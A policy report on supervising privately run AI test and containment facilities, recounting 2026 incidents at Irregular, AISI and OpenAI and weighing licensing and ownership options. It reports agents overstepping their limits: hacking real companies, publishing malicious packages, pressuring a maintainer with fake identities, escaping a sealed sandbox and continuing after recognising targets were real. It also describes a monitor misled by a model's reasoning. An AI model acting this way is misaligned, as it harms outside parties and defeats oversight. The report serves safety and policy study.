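# Supervising privately run facilities that test or contain AI models

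## What the facilities are and who has a stake in them

An AI test facility is a computing environment, together with its premises and staff, in which people test an advanced AI model in isolation or hold it back from release. Private firms, non-profits and the companies that build the models run such facilities, as does a government institute in the United Kingdom. Much of the work concerns dangerous skills, especially hacking. A model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into computers, and its developer wants to know how good before the public can use it. The testing is itself risky, because the direct way to find out whether a model can attack a network is to let it attack one. In the summer of 2026, several models under test reached real systems outside the exercise, which made public supervision of these facilities a practical question.

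### What happens in a test

A tester gives the model a goal, a description of its surroundings and some tools, such as a command line on which it can run code. The model then works through many steps without human help. A model that does this is called an agent, and each session is called a run. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for several leading developers, hides a "flag", a random string of characters that nobody could guess, in the target system. The agent must find it within a limited number of interactions. The run counts as a success if the string appears in the agent's commands, their output or the agent's reply, so no expert has to judge the attempt.

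The target can be one flawed program or a whole cyber range, a controlled imitation of a real organisation's network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, moved from public puzzles to its own ranges. The puzzles were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder would have to evade. The institute's ranges have realistic network layouts, defensive software and a mix of operating systems.

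Some tests use real products. For the benchmark in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the firm keeps racks of phones and routers, along with databases and other widely used software. It plants no flaws in them and resets everything so that each run starts from the same configuration. Models have found previously unknown weaknesses in these products, which Irregular is reporting to the manufacturers. Until the manufacturers fix them, the facility holds working knowledge of how to break into products that many people own.

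A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, keeps all this away from the outside world. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts the barriers into three kinds. Limits on tooling restrict what the agent can do, for instance whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from breaking out into the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems it can reach, including the internet. In AISI's design, the model itself runs elsewhere, and a control program outside the sandbox passes in the commands the model requests. The sandbox therefore confines what the model does, but protecting the model from theft requires separate measures.

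Isolation is also a matter of degree. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes a July 2026 exercise in which AISI gave its agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. A facility that does this cannot rely on complete isolation. It needs a written limit on which systems the model may touch during a run, called an authorised boundary, and a way to detect when the model crosses it.

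Many of these runs take place with the model's protective filters switched off. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, programs that detect and block misuse. With those in place, a tester may not be able to tell whether an attack failed because the model lacks the skill or because a filter stopped it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model and for the ability to turn safeguards off. When safeguards are reduced, safety depends more on the facility's own barriers. After its own incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in a technical report that the guardrails on its public products, which were not part of the test, would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

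Testers log the agent's actions, and the logs accumulate quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 141,006 runs to review from its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

### Four kinds of facility

Evaluators are organisations, separate from developers, that test models, and some have their own facilities. Irregular is the best-known example. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular was testing models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI when those models got onto the internet. The firm builds most of its test material in-house so that no model has been trained on the answers. This makes the material valuable and gives Irregular a reason to show it to as few people as possible.

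Developers also test models in their own facilities. OpenAI's July incident began in an internal environment where the company was measuring the hacking skill of an unreleased research model. Outsiders sometimes work in these facilities. In November 2026 OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff act as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, so the assessors work on OpenAI's premises and equipment.

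AISI's research environment is the clearest example of a government facility, though private work goes into it. In the July exercise, the institute put seven models through 122 runs in four days. SpecterOps, a security firm, sells ready-made and custom ranges, with hosting, to governments and AI companies. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note from AISI thanking the firm for designing and building ranges that the institute calls "foundational" to its research on multi-step attacks. AISI has also helped its American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as well as METR and Apollo Research, to adopt its sandboxing software.

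A facility can also exist to hold a model that its developer is keeping from release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's internal rules. That level is roughly the ability to attack well-defended targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model and extra monitoring. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Anthropic had earlier limited the release of its Mythos model, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

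Containing a model takes longer than testing one, and the facility must keep thieves out as well as keep the model in. During containment, the developer continues to test the model and may use it for internal work. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during this period, often long before release.

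### Who owns what

The owner of a facility holds title to its equipment and premises. The operator runs it day to day and may not own it. For example, a client that rents a hosted range from SpecterOps tests on a network that it does not maintain. The developer built the model and usually owns its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The supervisor is a public authority with power over the facility. An inspector, who may be an official or a private body, checks the facility and reports to the supervisor.

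One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and operator when it tests its own models in its own environment. AISI operates a facility and evaluates models in it. Although AISI is part of the state, it is not a supervisor, because its published work is research and testing rather than oversight of facilities run by others.

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in a room it owns, using its own racks, phones and routers. The developer has agreed to load a copy of the model onto a server there but still owns the weights. A specialist firm supplies the simulated network and its hidden answers under license for the test. If a supervisor seals the room to preserve evidence, it locks up the property of three companies, two of which may have done nothing wrong. If it copies the disks instead, it leaves with the test answers and a model that others may want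 to steal. The answers lose their value once they circulate, since later models may learn them in training.

Evaluators worry about such leaks even when working with developers. AISI has sought "non-logging guarantees", promises that a developer will not record the questions an evaluator asks its model. In other tests, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator connects to the model remotely. An inspector at the testing facility could then examine the sandbox and the logs but would learn little about how well the developer guards the model.

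Some people have a stake in a facility without owning anything inside it. A phone manufacturer has an interest in how the facility guards an unpublished flaw in its phone. Anyone who runs a website or maintains free software that an escaped agent might attack also has a stake. These people have no contract with the operator and usually don't know the test is happening.

### Two meanings of "third party"

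In most writing about AI testing, a third-party evaluator is one outside the developer. According to AISI, an outsider's findings carry more weight than the company's own because the outsider is free of the developer's conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test for. But an evaluator that tests in its own facility is also the facility's operator and has an interest in finding its own arrangements sound, so the third party for the facility is the supervisor or the inspector.

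The distinction mattered in 2026. Irregular was separate from its clients, but that did not correct a setting that left its test environment open to the internet. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* draws the lesson for customers, who often cannot see the evaluator's infrastructure: "Independent testing needs evidence about the tester." The same holds for a public body. AISI is outside every developer, yet it operated the environment from which agents acted against real people in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another UK agency. That support falls short of supervision by a body with the power to refuse a restart.

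Embedded assessors are harder to classify. They belong to outside organisations but work inside the developer, on terms the developer has agreed to. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models still in training, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual property reasons, and that it selects the employees Apollo's staff may speak to. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can grant extensive access and still control it, whereas a supervisor's right of entry would not depend on the developer's consent.

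### Facility, model and developer

Evaluating a model, auditing its developer and supervising a facility are different jobs, though the same experts may do all of them. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditors check whether the developer controls its models in the way it claims. Supervisors check whether a facility can safely contain the tests that people run in it.

An evaluation can fail even in a secure facility if the evaluators have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, said in a statement that it had agreed on five business days with Astra before the model's release but received four, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. An evaluation can also succeed when containment fails, because an agent's escape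 may show exactly how skilled the model is.

An audit is broader than a model evaluation. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model is in use. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The agreed scope of such an audit could well include the developer's own test environment, but it would not naturally include an evaluator's facility, which belongs to a different company. So a developer could pass an audit, and its model could pass an evaluation, without anyone outside Irregular having checked Irregular's network.

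Supervising a facility may also be easier, in one respect, than judging whether a model is safe. In its early account, AISI judged the science of evaluation too young to certify a model as safe. Whether a test machine has a route to the internet is a more ordinary engineering question, and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that closing such a route is a matter of "basic control measures". That description is fair for the Irregular case but fits OpenAI's less well, because the agents there got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

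### Why governments depend on private facilities

The simplest reason is expertise. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now AISI, UK ministers conceded that governments could not regulate AI well without understanding it better. The institute narrowed that gap but still went to a private firm for its ranges. Few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

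Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, according to Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research. AISI's lightest tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the report, and its most thorough tier can take several weeks for the testing alone. Nobody can build a range in that time, so the work goes to evaluators that already have one ready.

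The number of models and versions also adds to the demand for testing. AISI has suggested that a more sophisticated approach would test a model before release and again after a major update, after the addition of a new tool such as web search, or when outside research shows how to get more out of an existing model. Official demand is growing too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. A government could run more of this testing itself, and state evaluators can draw on national security information that private ones lack. How much it should run is a separate choice. For now, much of what governments know about dangerous capabilities comes from facilities they do not control.

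Some pressures on a private operator discourage caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over those who test their models. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that insists on another two weeks to check its network may lose the contract, while much of the harm from an escape would fall on third parties. Because a few evaluators serve many developers, one evaluator's fault can also affect many companies. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem in a single test scenario. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut the models it tests off from the internet entirely, and does not plan to reconnect them until it has a new process for keeping them contained.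 On that account, Irregular itself will decide when the process is good enough.

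## What went wrong in test facilities in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI models under test acted against real organisations from three facilities, run by Irregular, AISI and OpenAI. Irregular had left its test network connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had connected its network on purpose but did not tell the agents what they could use the connection for. OpenAI had sealed its network, but its models broke out. A supervisor would need a different check to catch each failure. At all three facilities, the models reached real systems before the operator noticed.

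### An open network at Irregular

In the tests at Irregular, models had to find a flag in a made-up company's network. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but their machines had a live connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the error came from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection until late July. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, so a model that got stuck could search the internet and treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

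Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs found three such incidents, involving six runs. In four of the six, the made-up target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

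*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic on 9 September 2026, raised the total to seven runs in four incidents. In the additional case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The AI agent Anthropic had used to search the logs had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records of model activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity.

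Models from three other developers did much the same at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the model's made-up target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta described the same coincidence of names. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), citing The Information, adds that Meta's model altered the victim's internal environment. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini hacked the three companies in May. One of them shared a name with the made-up target, and Gemini found credentials for the other two in public repositories.

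It is less clear who was at fault. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes a Meta statement that blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic accepts part of the blame, since either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the network, and apparently nobody checked that the two matched. An inspector who looked only at Irregular's network might have seen the internet connection and assumed the client wanted it, because some tests need it. To spot the error, the inspector would also have needed Anthropic's prompt.

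### An unstated boundary at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, though the institute acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

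The agents went outside through the connection that AISI had given them for downloading tools, without breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI explains that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI meant the agents to stay inside the simulated network, but they received only part of that rule. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Flawed prompts can't be the whole explanation, because other agents had all the instructions they needed and still went outside.

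The open connection also let separate runs affect one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An inspector who examined each run separately could have missed these interactions.

Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network restrictions, but not that they then attacked real targets. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A supervisor who had approved the arrangement for an earlier model could have made the same mistake.

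### A breached barrier at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It also reported that the agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI's models separately compromised a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud platform, according to The Next Web (2026).

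Checking the network settings before the tests could have exposed Irregular's open connection, but not a flaw that nobody knew about, so OpenAI had to rely on noticing the escape quickly. OpenAI's staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion and shut it down without help, KQED reports.

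Some press reports, including ones in The Irish Times and The Next Web, link Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the cases at Irregular and AISI are separate from that breach. The distinction matters for the scope of supervision because rules covering only outside evaluators would not have reached the facility where models got past a barrier.

### Whether the models stopped themselves

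Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic's models were less consistent. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself it was in a simulation. The research model attacked a real company but stopped when it realised its mistake.

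In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the logs and changed the evidence they saw. Anthropic found that stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model may have held back by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the restarts. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

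Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably too high, because Anthropic used an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether training has improved the newer models or whether they are more aware of being in a test. If they are more aware, their restraint in a simulation is weak evidence of how they would act on a real network. Even if training has improved them, they still took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, which is far too often for a facility to rely on their restraint.

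### Who noticed, and when

The table compares the cases. The dates of the Hugging Face attack (11 to 13 July) and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Models and facility | Owner and operator | Intended isolation | Kind of failure | Who detected it, and how long it took | When clients and victims heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Irregular | No internet access | Set-up error | Anthropic: three incidents on 23–24 July, the earliest about three months old; a fourth in August, about seven months old | Anthropic notified Irregular and the first three victims on 27 July, but could not reach one of them at first | Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September |
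| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Irregular | No internet access | Set-up error | Irregular, in its late-July review | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Irregular | No internet access | Set-up error | Irregular, in its late-July review | Irregular told Meta in late July | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google's model at Irregular | Irregular | No internet access | Set-up error | Irregular, about two months after the tests in May | Irregular told Google in late July; Google says it made sure the victims knew | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it on 18 September |
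| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at AISI | AISI | Separate from AISI's other systems; internet open on purpose | Unclear authorised boundary | AISI, on 28 July, three days after the activity began | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, before publication | AISI, 4 August |
| OpenAI's models at OpenAI | OpenAI | Sealed environment | Barrier overcome | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July, a week after it ended | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

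Each discovery led to the next. Hugging Face caught the intruders, and OpenAI traced them to its own tests and announced this publicly. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old runs for anything similar. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and informed Irregular the following Monday. Irregular then informed the other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

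Anthropic's cases therefore surfaced because a competitor had disclosed a breach. No routine check at Anthropic or Irregular had found them, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed third-party tests especially, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test logs. It deserves some credit for looking, since the findings were seriously embarrassing. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, that the review and quick disclosure were encouraging but the apparent lack of live monitoring was concerning.

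Google, by contrast, decided it did not need to disclose the breaches publicly because the model had not damaged the companies. The public learned of the breaches from a newspaper about four months later. Google did notify authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

AISI was much faster. It reported containing the incident about one hour after the alert, but by the time of the alert the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. If the agent had sent the same data over an ordinary connection, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

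Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the agent is supposed to be hacking. Ordinary security tools flag most of its legitimate work, and at Irregular the real attacks usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Anthropic later checked whether its own monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. A monitor that reads logs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the log, the monitor flagged about 50%. An operator could therefore truthfully tell a supervisor that it monitors every run and still miss such an attack.

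### The dispute over Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, argues that the developers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they all stem from one test scenario. It puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, and their background check missed the real domain, which was not widely known. Irregular attributes this to "human oversight", meaning a mistake by its staff. The firm also says that clients typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

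Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected the argument about how to count the incidents. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also objected that Irregular gives several explanations for the clash of names: its staff missed the match, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test is written. Irregular promises to recheck names continuously, but this would help directly only with new domains. Irregular's post gives no dates or total count, and Woodward found nothing in it that an outsider could test.

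Anthropic's disclosure is harder for Irregular to answer. Each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different made-up scenario, and only one depended on a name. A perfect name check would not have stopped the booby-trapped package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The cases share the open connection, and an engineer who has to close it can reasonably call it one fault. A supervisor also has to know how many organisations the models attacked, because each one needs to be told and may have been harmed.

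Adding up the developers' disclosures does not give the total number of victims. Irregular says that models from several clients targeted the same domain, so two developers may have reported the same victim. Each developer sees only its own runs. Only Irregular can see the runs of all its clients, so a supervisor with the power to demand records would get the total from Irregular.

Irregular says it waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented in public, but Google's case was still unpublished, although Irregular had told Google about it weeks earlier. The public record in August therefore showed three affected developers when there were four. One complaint in The Record, that Irregular didn't say whether the affected outsiders knew, seems unfair. Irregular writes that it made sure they did, though it gives no names or dates.

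Irregular's failure rate offers limited reassurance because the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate is close to 1 in 10,000, the firm could expect a stray attack every few releases. Anthropic's first count works out at about 1 run in 23,500, and those few runs still led to break-ins at three organisations. At such a low rate, a small sample of runs would probably contain no attacks.

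### Public and private operation

AISI's incident is evidence that public operation alone does not make a test facility safe. The institute has no shareholders and does not depend on developers' fees, yet it left internet access open, switched off the models' filters and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. About 1 in 12 of its runs went out of bounds, a far higher share than Irregular reports. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately and counted some minor actions. But both operators took the risk because they wanted realistic results, and a change of ownership would not remove that motive. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* records Irregular's argument that some tests lose their value without internet access.

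Lack of money does not easily explain the failure at the private facility either. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Finding the open connection required someone to test the network before a run, which costs little compared with these sums.

AISI, the public operator, did better at disclosure. Within a week of the alert, it had named the models, counted the actions and published the time of detection. The Record contrasts this with Irregular's post, which lacks comparable detail. One comparison is weak evidence that public bodies are generally more open, though AISI did not have to wait for any client's announcement.

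Most of what the public knows about these incidents still comes from the companies and the institute involved. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to logs and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also plans a review by METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from the incident investigation and deals with the pace of the company's research. Self-reporting has already proved unreliable on basic facts, as Anthropic revised both the number of incidents and its explanation for them within six weeks of its first post.

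## Dividing control from ownership

When Irregular cut its tests off from the internet, it kept the power to decide when to reconnect them. A government could take over that decision without buying any servers, because ownership is a bundle of rights that the law can separate. In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven elements of ownership, including possession, management, income and a ban on harmful use. The ban means that, on his account, even a full owner lacks complete control. A supervisor of a test facility needs little beyond some of the management powers.

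### Seven rights over a facility

A supervisor needs the right to enter a test facility in person and to log in to its systems. Inspectors can check many network settings remotely, but they may have to visit to find a stray cable or a test phone with a working mobile connection. Visits take staff away from their work, can interrupt a test, and increase the number of people who might leak its answers. The operator can still keep out everyone else, including competitors and journalists.

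Access to records would have been even more useful in 2026, because Irregular and its clients each held part of the evidence about the open connection. The power to see records therefore has to cover a client's instructions for a test as well as the operator's files. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that public bodies have access to what both auditors and the audited companies know. Disclosure could expose test answers and clients' models, so inspectors should read most files on the operator's machines and copy only what they need. Prices, business plans and research unrelated to containment can stay private.

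Requiring approval is worthwhile for design changes that weaken isolation or make an escape more dangerous, such as opening an internet connection or bringing in a much more capable model. A rule requiring fresh approval would have forced AISI to reconsider its open internet access as models improved. Waiting for approval is a problem for an operator whose clients are in a hurry, but a supervisor can reduce the delay by approving a standard set-up once and reviewing only departures from it. The operator still chooses its test questions, software and staff. Approval can also make supervision less effective, because an official who has signed off on a design may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

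A supervisor has to be able to halt runs immediately. Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems within about an hour, so a supervisor who needed a court hearing first would often be too late. A stop order, a binding instruction to halt some or all runs, can make the operator lose a contract and delay the developer's release, so there is good reason to allow a quick appeal afterwards. The order does not let the supervisor choose which tests the facility runs instead.

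Supervisors do not normally need custody of model weights. An inspector can check the barriers around a model without holding a copy, and a second copy in a government office would give thieves a second target. After an incident, investigators may need the exact version involved, but a power to forbid the operator from deleting it would usually be enough. The operator would need some extra storage, and the developer would lose some control over where copies of its model exist, but the developer would still own the model and could keep using its own copy.

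Google decided for itself that the public did not need to hear about its model's three break-ins. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A supervisor therefore needs the power to publish its findings without the operator's consent, and to tell victims before it publishes. The owner bears any resulting damage to its reputation. Test answers should stay confidential while the test is in use, and software flaws until the manufacturer has fixed them.

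A sale could give control of the facility to a developer whose models it tests, or to a buyer with poor security. The supervisor need not restrict the sale as long as permission to run dangerous tests does not pass automatically to the buyer. Under American nuclear law, for example, the owner of a reactor needs the regulator's consent before transferring control of its licence. The requirement may delay a deal and deter some bidders, but the seller still sets the price and keeps the money.

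### Five ways to arrange control

Governments can combine these rights in several ways. The table shows where the power to stop a test lies in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a test | What stays private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership and operation | The public body that runs the facility | Only what clients bring in | The operator may have no outside check |
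| Public ownership, private operator | The operator, or the government as owner and customer | The operator's fee and its own methods | The government may depend on its contractor |
| Private ownership under licence and inspection | The operator, or the supervisor by stop order | Title, income, choice of clients and methods | The supervisor needs skilled staff |
| Private ownership under licensed private regulators | The operator, or its chosen regulator within powers set by government | The same, plus the choice of regulator | Operators may prefer a lenient regulator |
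| Contract alone | The operator, or a client whose contract allows it | Nearly everything | People outside the contract have no say |

A government that runs a facility itself holds every right over it, but AISI's July incident shows that a public operator also needs someone to check it.

The US Department of Energy owns seventeen national laboratories, and contractors run sixteen of them. At Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the department changed contractors in 2006 and 2018 but kept the site. Keeping the site is valuable there because it contains plutonium and specialised buildings. An AI test facility consists largely of ordinary computers, and its scarce resource is staff, who might not stay under a new contractor. Public ownership would therefore give the government less control over an AI test facility than it does over Los Alamos.

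Relying on contracts alone is close to the present arrangement. A client can bargain for strong rights, including the right to inspect the network and stop a run, but a company attacked by an escaped agent would have had no part in the negotiations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few developers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests that the White House could fill the gap for now by calling developers and asking them to let evaluators in. He expects the companies to agree because they fear what might follow a refusal, but he calls this state of affairs objectionable and would prefer legislation. An operator would have little idea in advance what such a call might demand, and no obvious way to appeal.

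Licensing ties the supervisor's powers to the permission to operate, so they continue when the owner or client changes. The business stays in private hands, but someone in government has to understand the networks well enough to use those powers.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government make up for its lack of technical skill by setting the outcome it wants and licensing several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Gillian Hadfield studies regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. Each company must buy the services of one regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. If audits show that a regulator is missing the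 required outcome, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, an expert group appointed by the government would license companies to test advanced models by attacking them. The group would assess whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors produce dangerous toxins. It would decide case by case what "high confidence" means and add more specific requirements as it learned. Hadfield and Clark argue that this keeps choices about values with an accountable government and gives private firms a commercial reason to invent better oversight methods. They doubt that government engineers would have the same incentive.

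The scheme is harder to apply to containment, because the government has to measure outcomes. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, but escapes from test facilities are rare, and the ones at Irregular went unnoticed for weeks or months. A private regulator with a clean record might be competent, lucky or unaware of escapes. The government could get better evidence by opening a harmless route out of a test network and checking whether the regulator found it. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for regulators of drones, in which officials would try to break into the systems. Their model also needs enough customers to support several competing regulators, which may be difficult with so few organisations running facilities.

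*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that joined would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they wrongfully harm) when the harm came from a customer misusing their model. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, which would end the protection for every company it had certified.

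Ball's incentive does little for test facilities. He excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models, and he writes that OpenAI "could and likely should" be liable if a model escaped a secure test environment and defrauded people. That is sensible, since the victims would otherwise bear the loss, but it leaves a developer unprotected against the main risk of running a facility. The proposal also offers nothing to an evaluator such as Irregular, which has no customers using a model of its own. Mass revocation might also be hard to carry out in a small market, where it would strip protection from companies that had done nothing wrong.

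Several US states have begun to adopt or study a related idea, independent verification organisations, in which private bodies check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues would not let these bodies decide which risks call for regulation. They also warn that enthusiasm for the idea is growing faster than the institutions are being designed, which could let the industry capture its own overseers.

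### Which audits a public body should do itself

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, ranging from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of the auditing of products such as radio devices, which are less dangerous and too numerous for officials to check one by one.

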